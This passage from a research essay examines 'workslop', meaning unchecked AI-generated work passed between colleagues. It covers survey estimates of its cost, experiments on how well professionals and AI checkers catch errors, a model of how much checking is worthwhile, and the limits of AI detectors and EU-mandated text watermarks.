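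The share of workers affected is the most reliable input, but its support is limited. *Workslop* (2026), the academic paper by the same team (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues), puts it at 38% of 962 workers, and BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* puts it at 40% of 1,004. These figures probably come from the same survey with different respondents excluded, so neither confirms the other.

The time estimate is weaker. BetterUp gives 1 hour and 56 minutes per instance on one page and 1 hour and 51 minutes on another, while Liebscher and colleagues report about 3.4 hours a month. The $186 fits only the monthly figure, which implies pay of $55 an hour, or about $114,000 a year. If it covered a single instance, pay would be $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year. The $186 therefore probably covers nearly two instances a month, although BetterUp's infographic presents it as the cost of one.

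The largest problem is that the total omits the sender's time. According to BetterUp, recipients spent about 20 minutes longer on each instance than the sender would have needed to do the work properly, which puts the original job at about 91 minutes. If the sender spent ten minutes producing the AI version and the recipient spent 111 minutes dealing with it, the company used 121 minutes on a 91-minute job. Of the recipient's 111 minutes, 30 were a loss to the company and 81 were work shifted from the sender. On those assumptions, the $9 million falls to about $2.4 million.

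BetterUp calls its total a minimum because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover. But the total also leaves out the sender's savings, which would lower it.

Even taken at face value, the total is a small part of what a company that size spends on staff. If 38% of workers lose 3.4 hours a month, the average worker loses 1.3 hours, or about 18 minutes a week, which is less than 1% of working time. The burden is uneven, though. BetterUp found that 54% of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5% of employees who don't manage anyone.

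The surveys also cover only the poor work that recipients notice. The manager who copied an invented figure from the analyst's report into a budget thought the report was fine, and would have told BetterUp that it caused no extra work. BetterUp's figures include the cost of handling bad AI work but not the later effects of undetected errors.

### Later surveys

In April 2026 Founder Reports, a business publication, surveyed 2,078 employed Americans. According to a release that the radio station Q92.3 carried, 45% had fixed or redone a coworker's work that they believed relied too heavily on AI. Of all respondents, 7% did so regularly, 22% had done it a few times and 16% once or twice. Among daily AI users, 59% had fixed or redone such work. They may work in offices with more AI text or be quicker to suspect it.

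BetterUp and Stanford surveyed nearly 2,300 more workers and leaders in the US, Canada and the UK between September 2025 and March 2026. BetterUp's *Workslop*, a page for Canadian employers, reports that 44% of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month. Across the three countries, one in ten respondents said at least half of the AI-generated work colleagues sent them was unhelpful or poor.

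Both surveys found that around two in five office workers run into the problem, most of them only occasionally. Neither is a true replication, because Founder Reports asked a different question and BetterUp was checking its own result.

### Why people send it

Many of the people who complain about workslop also send it. Liebscher and colleagues found that 52.7% of their respondents had sent workslop, and BetterUp's Canadian figure is 55%. Both are higher than the shares who had received any, partly because the question about receiving covered only the past month. Kate Niederhoffer, BetterUp's chief scientist, said in RNZ's *What is workslop?* that the true number of senders is probably higher, and that most senders are overwhelmed rather than deceitful.

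The share of AI users who admit to sending workslop depends heavily on the question. A reposted version of the Axios article reports that 18% admitted to it. BetterUp's higher figure counts anyone who thought at least some of the work they send "may be" workslop, which is easier to admit.

Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report results that bear more directly on unreviewed documents because they asked about checking rather than quality. They surveyed 32,352 workers in 47 countries. Among those who use AI at work, 66% had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 55% had presented AI-generated work as their own. These are also self-reports of past behavior, and someone who did either of these things once counts the same as someone who does it daily.

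Management pressure is part of the reason people send workslop. Liebscher and colleagues found that sending it was more common among people whose organizations encouraged AI use, who had little say over how they used it, and who did not feel safe speaking up at work. It was also more common among people who trusted AI highly, some of whom presumably thought their work was good. In BetterUp's first survey, 41% said leaders had encouraged them to use AI without explaining how or why.

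Based on its later survey, BetterUp attributes workslop to blanket requirements to use AI, overload, and declining trust in employers. A worker whose manager counts AI use can satisfy the requirement by generating a document that nobody needs. BetterUp also reports that trust in one's team "reduced workslop by 61%", but a survey can only show that the two are correlated. Teams whose members trust one another may also have better managers and lighter workloads. BetterUp sells coaching meant to build that kind of trust, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that trust reduces workslop.

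Pressure from managers makes it harder to assign blame. The philosopher de Fine Licht (2026) points out in *AI Workslop* that the definition of workslop covers the output and the tool but not the effort behind them. Someone who put in no effort can produce an empty report, but so can someone who worked hard without enough time or knowledge, and the recipient may be angry at the wrong person. Managers control workloads, deadlines, training and what the organization rewards, while workers control whether they use AI for a given task, how carefully they check the output, what they disclose and what they pass on.

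He argues that producing workslop is wrong when it imposes a substantial burden that the sender could reasonably have prevented and that would not have arisen anyway. He considers it permissible when the harm is minor or working conditions make it unavoidable. He would reserve punishment for high-stakes work and for people who repeatedly and deliberately offload work onto others. On this account, the analyst was wrong to leave the manager five hours of footnote checking. But if the manager had asked for a thirty-page report by the end of the afternoon, the manager would share the responsibility.

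This is only a partial excuse. An overworked analyst with no time to check sixty footnotes still has time to write that nobody has checked them. De Fine Licht himself lists telling others about such constraints as something workers control.

### What Microsoft employees expect of one another

The most detailed evidence on what colleagues think they owe one another comes from *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a study of which qualities Microsoft employees value in human colleagues and in AI tools. The researchers interviewed 22 employees for about an hour each. The interviewees kept raising obligations around sharing AI-supported work, which did not fit the list of personal qualities being studied. The researchers therefore added an optional question to the survey that followed, asking what counts as good or bad practice "when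 a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you".

In July and August 2026 the researchers invited 20,000 employees and received 2,146 responses, of which 1,534 remained after they removed incomplete, inattentive and implausibly fast ones. Of the remaining respondents, 1,018 answered the optional question, and the researchers could classify 991 of the answers. Two of the researchers approved a list of categories, and three language models then sorted every answer into those categories. An answer could fall into several categories, but at least two analysts had to agree on each one.

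The table shows the main results.

| What the answer named | Share of 991 answers |
|---|---|
| Reading and verifying the work before sending it | 63.6% |
| Understanding it well enough to judge it and answer for it | 21.8% |
| Costs that the sender shifts onto the reader | 18.9% |
| Challenging the model instead of accepting its answer | 16.6% |
| Signs in the text that nobody had reviewed it | 15.0% |
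| Saying that AI was involved, and how much | 11.9% |
| An accountable person, and checking that fits the stakes | 8.8% |
| Rejecting special disclosure | 5.0% |
| Saying what the sender had checked | 4.8% |
| Objecting to "please verify" | 1.4% |

People answered in their own words, so a low share does not mean that the rest disagreed. Still, more than five times as many people mentioned verification as mentioned disclosing AI use. At least for work passed between colleagues, this is better evidence that whoever signs a document must check it than that machine-written text needs a label.

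The balance might differ at other employers. Microsoft sells AI tools, and about seven in ten of the respondents used AI several times a day. Readers there learn almost nothing new from a label saying that AI was involved, but a client who assumes that a consultant wrote every word would learn something important. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to respond, and the answers show what employees say they expect, not how they behave.

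Respondents used "verification" to mean checking claims against sources or data, or running and testing code. Many also wanted people to understand what they shared. One wrote, "Vet what you share. If you don't understand it, don't share it." Another rejected the excuse that AI had generated the part a colleague was asking about. Respondents also doubted that a second AI could do the review. One objected to coworkers who answered code review requests with a generic AI review that the code's author could have run alone.

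A smaller group, 5.9%, objected to colleagues who delegated personal messages to AI or used it to profile and rank coworkers without their knowledge. Checking does not help with a personal message, because the recipient wants the sender's attention. An AI-written retirement note can be accurate and still disappoint. LessWrong users made a similar argument about testimony.

Of the 50 people who rejected special disclosure, some thought AI use too ordinary to mention, and one called it irresponsible not to use AI when it is available. Others blamed their employer. One accepted that attribution was good practice but said everyone at work put their work into AI, adding "I do too, because they tell me to". Senders also have a personal reason to stay quiet, since people who disclose AI use tend to lose some of their readers' trust.

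### Why "please verify" does not disclose enough

Fourteen respondents complained about colleagues who send AI-generated text with a warning to check it for accuracy. One wrote that "it's as if they're subcontracting the work to ME!" Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that such a warning is not a disclosure, because it turns a statement about the document into an instruction to the recipient. The sender admits to not having checked the text and leaves that work to the recipient.

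The warning also doesn't help the recipient decide what to check. If the analyst had written "AI-generated, please verify" on the report, the manager would still have faced sixty footnotes and five hours of checking. If the analyst had written that they had opened only the first forty sources, the manager could have started with the last twenty, which would take 100 minutes. In a good note, the sender therefore states what they checked, what they didn't, and who will check the rest. One respondent gave the example of a colleague who labels something a prototype, asks for opinions, and promises to validate particular parts before the next version. That colleague is asking for comments on an idea and remains responsible for the checking.

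Only fourteen people made this complaint. A bare warning is still better for the recipient than silence, because they at least know not to copy a figure straight into a budget. But a sender who is honest about the document in this way still unfairly leaves the recipient to check it.

### How recipients respond

The recipient's most direct response is to fix the work. In *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, ‘workslop’ is a giant time suck*, MacLellan (2025) describes managers who redid the work, sent it back, or worried about how to tell the sender that it was poor. Sending it back puts the burden of fixing it on the sender, but the recipient still has to read enough to explain what is wrong, and a junior employee may not dare to return it. BetterUp found that 16% of workslop went from leaders to their teams.

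Zety, a company that helps people write résumés, asked workers how their workplaces treat workslop. According to HR Dive, 39% said their workplace rejects it outright and corrects it, while 31% said people disapprove to some degree but let it pass.

Many recipients look for signs that a person took care, a practice Choudhuri and colleagues call the "forensics of care". Of the 149 answers in that category, 73 described output that nobody seemed to have reviewed, and 76 named stock phrases or formatting, such as long dashes, that respondents took as proof of neglect. Looking for these signs takes time and can mislead. Long dashes also appear in careful writing, and one respondent complained that a polished draft and a confident tone can hide that nobody checked the details.

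People then think less of the sender. In BetterUp's first survey, recipients rated the colleague who had sent workslop as follows:

- 54% thought them less creative, 50% less capable and 49% less reliable.
- 42% thought them less trustworthy, and 37% less intelligent.
- 32% were less willing to work with them again.

A third also told teammates or managers about the incident, Fortune reported. Niederhoffer and Jeff Hancock, who directs the Stanford lab, later said that executives had paid too much attention to the lost hours. In HR Brew's *Beyond workslop*, Niederhoffer said the damage to relationships was "much more insidious" and would last longer.

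A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the analyst writes a report like this one every month, and the manager finds an invented figure in one and checks all sixty footnotes in each report from then on. The checking takes five hours a month, more than the 3.4 hours the average recipient reports for all workslop. It continues even if the analyst has become more careful, because the manager can't see the change.

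Some of this loss of trust is useful, however. If the analyst doesn't check the reports, the manager was wrong to rely on them, and suspicion corrects that mistake. The loss is harmful when it falls on people who did nothing wrong, such as a careful colleague whose prose resembles a chatbot's.

People are increasingly tempted to answer AI with AI. Microsoft respondents described colleagues who pasted a question into a chatbot and returned the answer, although the person asking had probably tried that already. One respondent wrote a document, received a coworker's AI summary of it, and was asked whether the summary was correct. Another feared that AI would soon write both the message and the reply, with neither person involved. Choudhuri and colleagues give no count of such exchanges.

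A recipient who has AI summarize a thirty-page report can read the summary in two minutes and feel no burden, so surveys could report a smaller burden from workslop as summaries become more common. But the summary will repeat an invented figure from footnote 14 unless the model looks it up, and the recipient will see the figure without the footnote.

### Whether AI saves more time than it costs

In BetterUp's later survey, 84% of leaders said that AI saves them time, an average of 6.5 hours a week. By the earlier calculation, the average worker loses about 18 minutes a week to recognized workslop. Even if all workers, including leaders, saved only a tenth of the time leaders reported, they would still save about twice as much as they lose. This comparison is crude because it sets one group's guess against another's, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that workslop alone does not cancel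 the benefit of AI at work.

Vendors have produced larger estimates of the time lost. Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 American AI users. According to ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*, 92% said AI made them more productive, yet they spent an average of 4.5 hours a week revising, correcting or redoing AI output. That is nearly six times what recipients reported to Liebscher and colleagues, probably because Zapier's figure includes time people spend fixing their own AI output before anyone else sees it. Much of that work is the review that the Microsoft employees want from one another, so a company that eliminated it would look more efficient on this measure while its staff received worse work.

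Zety gives a less careful figure. It reported that two-thirds of workers spend "up to 6 hours or more" a week correcting errors from workslop, a range that includes any amount of time.

Workday, another software company, comes closest to a net estimate. According to HR Dive, it found that rework and low-quality output offset nearly 40% of the productivity gains from AI. If that is right, people who save ten hours keep about six. The figure is self-reported and comes from a company that sells AI products, but it does count both the time saved and the time lost.

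By BetterUp's numbers, each piece of workslop takes the company longer than doing the job properly would have. A company can still gain overall because most of its AI use goes better, but the gains and losses often fall on different people. An overall gain does little for a manager who receives work from twelve people and repairs it in the evening. In Lockey and Gillespie's survey, many workers reported efficiency gains, and more than a quarter reported a heavier workload.

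Measuring this cost properly would require following the same documents from sender to recipient, recording the time that the sender and every recipient spent on them, and comparing it with the time spent on similar documents written without AI. It would also require checking later for errors that nobody noticed at first. Neither BetterUp nor Microsoft's researchers did this. A company could run an experiment by assigning some teams to use AI for routine reports and others not to, and then sampling the reports for mistakes.

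Software is the easiest place to try to measure this extra work, because development systems record who wrote, reviewed and repaired each change. De Fine Licht cites a 2025 paper by Xu and colleagues whose title says that AI-assisted programming may reduce experienced developers' productivity by adding to their maintenance work. He also cites a study of how developers discuss AI-generated contributions, where a recurring complaint is that code now takes little effort to generate but a lot to review. curl's maintainers still had a heavy review load after the reports they received became accurate. A workslop survey would have missed most of their extra hours, because they spent them on good reports.

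## Whether human checking catches the errors

The workslop surveys cannot show whether a careful check by the sender would have caught the errors. Researchers have tested this by planting known errors in AI output, giving it to professionals to review, and counting how many they catch.

### Professionals reviewing AI output

The experiment closest to the analyst's case is a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the study. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit every draft before sending it, but on average they failed to correct two thirds of the flawed ones. For each flawed draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the problem, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% agreed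 that the drafts were trustworthy.

Twenty physicians are a small sample, and they may read differently when a real patient is waiting. All of them worked from AI drafts, so the study doesn't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. But they had the right training and the texts were short, so someone reviewing a thirty-page report on an unfamiliar market has a harder task.

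*EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. They did not always act on the errors they spotted. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong, only slightly more often than the 17% where it was right.

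Review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, an overview of software that writes medical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A person checking a transcript has a clear standard, because the text should match what somebody said, whereas Biro's physicians had to work out what a correct reply should contain.

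Good tools can also make people better at checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns court rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers who used an AI assistant that supplied citations judged more accurately whether a case met the legal requirements, and they finished 24% to 34% faster. The assistant helped them check documents rather than writing documents for them to approve.

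### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Aviation researchers first described it. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts a well-known medical example, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

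A larger recent experiment used a task more like the analyst's. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers extract greenhouse gas emissions figures from tables in company reports. Each worker received suggested answers, some of them wrong. Workers who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, presumably because agreeing was easier. The analyst is in the same position, since finding one false footnote may mean rewriting the section that depends on it.

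Workers who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, and attitude toward AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor. Bonuses for good work had no consistent effect. This counts slightly against penalties, although a small bonus on a crowdwork site is a much weaker incentive than the threat of losing a law license.

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, of whom 56 used AI for clinical documents at least weekly. These users said they checked about 70% of the output line by line, though the true share may well be lower because people tend to overstate their own diligence. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less. Yet 64% of these users had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

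The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested it in pathology by having participants assess tissue images with AI advice. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but when they did follow it, their results deteriorated more. The experiment's time limit may not have resembled a real deadline, and judging images differs from reading a report.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out what excessive trust costs in a simple model. A reviewer keeps looking for an error in a draft until more looking is no longer worth the time. With all costs in minutes:

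break-even error rate = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it)

checking time = average time to find an error × ln(drafts' error rate ÷ break-even error rate)

Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. Fixing an error rather than missing it then saves 590 minutes, so further checking saves time only while the error rate is above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. If a fifth of the drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each one for about 16 minutes, after which 0.85% of drafts will still go out with an error.

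If the reviewer believes that only 2% of drafts are wrong, they stop after about four minutes, and 8.5% of drafts go out with an error. They appear to save 12 minutes per draft, but the work takes 34 minutes longer once the extra errors are dealt with. In the model, better AI mainly shortens the checking. A reviewer who knows the true error rate lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, whether 20% or 5% of the drafts were wrong to begin with.

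This theory's weakest assumption is that anyone who looks long enough will find the error. A reviewer can spend an hour rereading a sentence that misdescribes a survey and still miss the error if they never open the survey.

### Lookup, reading and missing information

Professionals miss even invented references, which are the easiest errors to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, in which about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one such reference at three language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Searching for a title takes about a minute, so the peer reviewers almost certainly did not search. These cases show that reviewers rarely look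 up references, but they don't show how many errors reviewers would catch if they did.

A reviewer who looks up a misdescribed source, such as the real decision cited in *Leiske v. Kidd*, finds that it exists and is only reassured. No experiment seems to have planted misdescribed sources in ordinary reports and counted how many professionals catch them. This is a serious gap, because misdescribed sources are the error that better models are most likely to still make.

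The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how well clinicians check notes. In one study, clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of the facts missing from a note. Fox and colleagues consider this an optimistic upper limit.

An omission is hard to catch because the text contains nothing wrong. If the analyst's report leaves out a competitor that entered the market last spring, every sentence and footnote can be accurate, and only a reader who already knows about the competitor will notice the gap. Biro's physicians caught between a quarter and a third of both the omissions and the plain mistakes. Radiologists who looked for words missing from a report did better, finding 61.8% on average, but a missing word often leaves a sentence that reads oddly.

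### When there is more to review than time allows

Reviewers who know exactly what to do may still lack the time. Naito describes what happens next in terms of three quantities: the number of documents that need review, the time it takes to review one properly, and the time the reviewers have. Real review is possible only if:

documents × time per document ≤ reviewers' available time

Suppose twelve analysts each send a manager a monthly report like the one on competitors. Reading one report and opening all 60 sources takes five hours and 40 minutes, so checking all twelve reports takes 68 hours. If the manager has 20 hours, each report gets 100 minutes. Reading it takes 40 minutes, which leaves enough time to check twelve of the 60 footnotes, so the chance that footnote 14 is among them is one in five.

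In Naito's account, reviewers at an overloaded institution keep approving documents and reporting how many they have handled, so the institution appears to work as before, but they no longer examine the substance. In this nominal review, some reviewers approve documents in batches, while others judge them by the author's reputation or employer.

An institution's records can hide a decline in checking. If 20 of 100 reports are flawed and reviewers catch half of those, they record ten errors and miss ten. If the number of reports doubles, the share that are flawed stays the same, and hurried reviewers catch only a fifth of the 40 flawed reports, they record eight errors and miss 32. Quality then appears to have improved because fewer errors were recorded.

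Better AI does not necessarily solve the problem. In Naito's example, an agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, and harmful approvals still rise by half. Hiring helps only for a while. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Naito concludes that institutions must limit what they admit for review, much as arXiv and curl have done.

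The argument is theoretical, and nobody has measured where the limit lies in a real office. It concerns institutions that must accept work from anyone, such as courts, journals and patent offices. The manager is in a better position because an employer can ask for shorter or fewer reports, but a manager who signs all twelve every month has no obvious reason to ask.

### What a tutor's checking was worth to students

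Recipients gain most from a sender's check when they could not have done it themselves. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) examines such a case in a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university. The course is split into microeconomics and macroeconomics, each worth 50 marks in a single exam. In 2024/25 the lecturer for the second half used Google's NotebookLM, which writes from documents the user uploads, to produce a podcast, a list of common questions and a study guide with a quiz for each week.

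A teaching assistant whom the students knew compared all the materials with the slides and readings. She checked that definitions matched and that the sources supported the quiz answers, and had the tool redo anything vague. The students then received the materials labeled "AI-generated and academically verified". The course had no such materials in its first half or at any time the year before.

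Dang and Nguyen compared how the marks for each half changed between the two years, with 85 students in each year.

| Half of the course | Average 2023/24 | Average 2024/25 | Students below 30 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no AI materials | 35.87 | 34.26 | 6, then 16 |
| Second, checked AI materials in 2024/25 | 34.12 | 34.85 | 20, then 9 |

The average fell by 1.61 marks in the first half and rose by 0.73 in the second, which gives the materials an estimated advantage of 2.34 marks out of 50. About three quarters of this came from the weakest fifth of students. The share of students scoring below 30 fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the first half. A mark of 30 is the threshold for an upper second, which many British employers require.

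The result for weaker students is more robust than the average advantage. When Dang and Nguyen removed the five lowest-scoring students from the earlier year, the average advantage shrank to 1.56 marks and was no longer statistically significant, but the reduction in students below 30 remained about 21 points. Students may also have moved revision time from the first half to the second.

The study's biggest limitation is that no group received the same materials unchecked. Free podcasts and quizzes could have helped weaker students even if nobody had verified them. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the AI materials and expert checking, but not how much of it came from the checking. Interviews suggest that the checking at least made students more willing to use the materials. One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant).

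By the assistant's own estimate, producing and checking the materials took about two and a half hours over five weeks, or 1.8 minutes per student. If all 85 students had each spent two and a half hours checking, the total would have been more than 212 hours, and the students who most needed the materials would have been the least able to spot a wrong definition. The task was also unusually manageable because the assistant knew the subject and had every source at hand, whereas the analyst's chatbot could draw on anything on the internet.

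### What AI checkers catch and miss

Peer reviewers neglect to check references. Software can look up sixty in moments, but a person has to confirm what it flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined papers on computing education and began with 464 suspicious references. A cautious manual check found that 30 of them were clearly invented. Some of the others were also unsound, but treating all 464 as invented would have meant falsely accusing many authors.

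*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which had reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers led nowhere. The checking program had misread the PDF files, joining identifiers to the next word, losing the spaces in titles and mistaking pieces of tables for references.

Asking a second model to review the whole text can catch more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI systems between March and June 2026. The best, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, while a commercial reviewing tool caught 30. The systems caught different errors, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

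Litvak did not check the systems' other comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. At two minutes each, judging them would take a person more than an hour and a half per paper. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives some idea of how many such comments are worth reading. People confirmed 83% of the mistakes that an earlier AI checker reported in 60 published papers, although the checker found only 60% of the errors that the researchers had inserted.

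Fox and colleagues measured the weakness on omissions by asking AI reviewers to score pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. Depending on the setup, the reviewers gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Chance would give 50%. The reviewers did better when told to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The best version of this method caught 36.9% of the omissions and raised a false alarm on 6.2% of the complete notes.

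AI reviewers can also check too little when told that a draft is reliable. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs, each containing nine financial figures, against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. A sender who tells a chatbot "this is nearly final, just confirm the references" may get a similar result.

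The European Commission does not count automated review as human review. Naito argues that a system that is sometimes wrong needs checking itself, so a person who approves a document because the software found nothing has certified something they have not examined. This reasoning also applies outside Europe. Kuhle's point about shared errors strengthens it, although the systems in Litvak's test only partly overlapped in what they caught.

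One could object that this rule prefers the weaker checker. Biro's physicians caught a third of the errors and GPT-5.5 caught 71%, but the tasks were too different to compare directly. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an older test on radiology reports in which GPT-4 found 82.7% of the planted errors and human readers found between 80% and 89%. *One note in three* (2026) cites a software company's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the software may have been too strict.

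These results support requiring people to use AI checkers, but give little support for replacing human reviewers with them. Someone still has to decide which of fifty comments are right and take responsibility for the document. A reviewer who opens the sources behind the flagged claims will probably catch more errors than one who only reads the document.

### How much checking to ask for

Few offices have the resources to check everything thoroughly, and Lijo's formula shows why they shouldn't try. The table applies the formula to a short brief, again assuming that a fifth of drafts contain an error, that finding one takes five minutes on average and that fixing it takes ten.

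| Later cost of a missed error | Checking worth doing | Briefs that still go out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | None | 20% |
| 1 hour | 3 to 4 minutes | 10% |
| 10 hours | 16 minutes | 0.85% |
| 100 hours | 27 minutes | 0.08% |

The pattern is more reliable than the minutes, which depend on invented inputs and assume a reviewer who knows where to look. The pattern also reflects only the total time spent. A sender who skips the check on a low-stakes memo may be making a sensible choice for the company, but should still tell the recipient that nobody has checked it.

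For ordinary internal work, a reasonable standard is to run a reference lookup, confirm whatever it flags, and open the source behind any figure that someone is likely to act on. If six figures in the analyst's report could end up in a budget, this takes half an hour. The analyst would then add a sentence saying they had not opened the other sources. This standard would have caught the problem with footnote 14 and is far more realistic than demanding five hours of checking on every report.

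A court filing, a medical record or a government policy needs more thorough checking, but adding approvals is a weak way to provide it. If each reviewer independently catches a third of the errors, two reviewers still miss four in nine. They will often miss more, because the same persuasive draft can mislead both.

Changing how the reviewers work should help more. At least one of them should know the subject. Before opening the draft, that person should list what the document ought to cover, adapting the method that helped Fox's AI reviewers find omissions, and then compare every claim with the passage that supports it. Several AI checkers from different companies can then look for what the people missed. This process would take a full working day for the analyst's report, so an organization that requires it has to accept fewer or shorter documents.

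An organization should also test whether its checking works. Naito suggests occasionally inserting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would expose review done in name only, which a signed checklist cannot do. Safely dropping the checks takes far more evidence. Lijo calculates that if each error wastes ten hours, an organization would need to find no errors in 352 drafts of the same kind to be 95% confident that checking was no longer worthwhile.

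## Whether readers can tell that a text was checked

An organization can plant errors to test its own reviewers, but the manager who opens the analyst's report sees only the finished text. Rules about AI often merge the question of whether a machine wrote a text with the question of whether a person checked it, though the answer to one does not determine the other. A machine wrote both the British teaching assistant's study guides and the analyst's report, but only the study guides were checked. If the lawyer in *State v. Smith* was right that nobody used AI on her citations, then a person produced them and nobody checked them.

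An AI detector can help identify who wrote a text, but not whether anyone checked it. Suppose a company's staff properly check 60% of the reports they write with AI. A manager who had a perfect detector and treated every flagged report as unchecked would be wrong about 60% of them, and would miss every unchecked report that a person wrote.

### How far to trust a detector

People are not good at spotting machine-generated text on their own. Naito cites experiments in which some people did better than chance, but accuracy was modest and varied widely, and people relied on flawed rules of thumb.

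Opinions of AI-detection software differ. LessWrong rejects posts above a detector's threshold, and the Effective Altruism Forum's moderators found theirs remarkably accurate in their own use. Bontcheva and colleagues, who wrote the EU's code of practice, were more cautious. In June 2026 they did not consider detection from wording alone mature enough to meet the AI Act's quality requirements. They made it optional for AI companies and allowed those that offer it to limit the results to verified experts. Neither judgment comes with an error rate, and the two concern different uses. A forum can tolerate some mistakes if authors can dispute a label, whereas a regulator may have to defend a finding in court.

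Anyone quoting an accuracy figure should say what kind of text it was measured on, because a figure for long English essays is weak evidence of accuracy on a two-paragraph email. The code's testing rules for AI companies are a reasonable guide. A company must measure errors on texts of varied length and subject, include texts that its system did not produce, and as far as possible avoid material it used to develop the tool.

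The proportion of a detector's flags that are wrong also depends on how many of the documents are machine-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written reports and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 500 of 1,000 reports are machine-written, it flags 450 of them and five human reports, so about one flag in 90 is wrong. If only 50 are machine-written, the same detector flags 45 of them and nine or ten human reports, so about one flag in six is wrong.

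Researchers dispute whether detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language more often than others. Learners may rely on common words and regular sentence patterns, which a detector could mistake for a model's. An overall false positive rate can hide this difference. If one author in ten writes in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of their texts but only 0.5% of everyone else's, its overall rate is still just under 1%. Anyone who uses a detector to punish people needs separate rates for the two groups, measured on the version in use, because results for an older version may not apply to it.

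Rewording AI-generated text also makes it harder to detect, whether the author is trying to hide something or just editing. An author who carefully revises a draft may therefore look less suspicious than one who checks every fact but leaves the prose alone. Wang and colleagues note that a detector's benchmark performance doesn't show that it deters anyone. They found little direct evidence so far of how authors adapt once a journal or conference adopts such rules.

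Detectors are better suited to estimating how common machine text is than to judging one author. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR for 2026 were written entirely by AI. Such an estimate can still be useful if the detector misclassifies some reviews, but a single error can lead to a false accusation against a reviewer.

### The marks that AI companies must add

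Some AI companies now add a hidden mark to text as the model writes it, which makes the text easier to identify. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can read. Systems already on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to the law firm Reed Smith. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), that grace period has ended, and companies that fail to comply face the same maximum fine as publishers that omit a required label.

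The code describes two kinds of mark. A file such as a PDF or Word document can carry metadata, a digitally signed and time-stamped record that AI generated the content. Plain text can carry only a watermark, a pattern that readers do not notice. Bontcheva and colleagues require watermarks for plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, but acknowledge that the watermarks may be less reliable in shorter text than in very long text.

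In one common watermarking method, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves as the model writes, and the model slightly favors one half. The division keeps changing, so a reader sees nothing odd. A program with the key counts the favored words, which should make up about 50% of human text but might make up 60% of marked text. A short text may have too few words to show this difference reliably.

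excess in standard deviations = (favored words − half of all words) ÷ (½ × √number of words)

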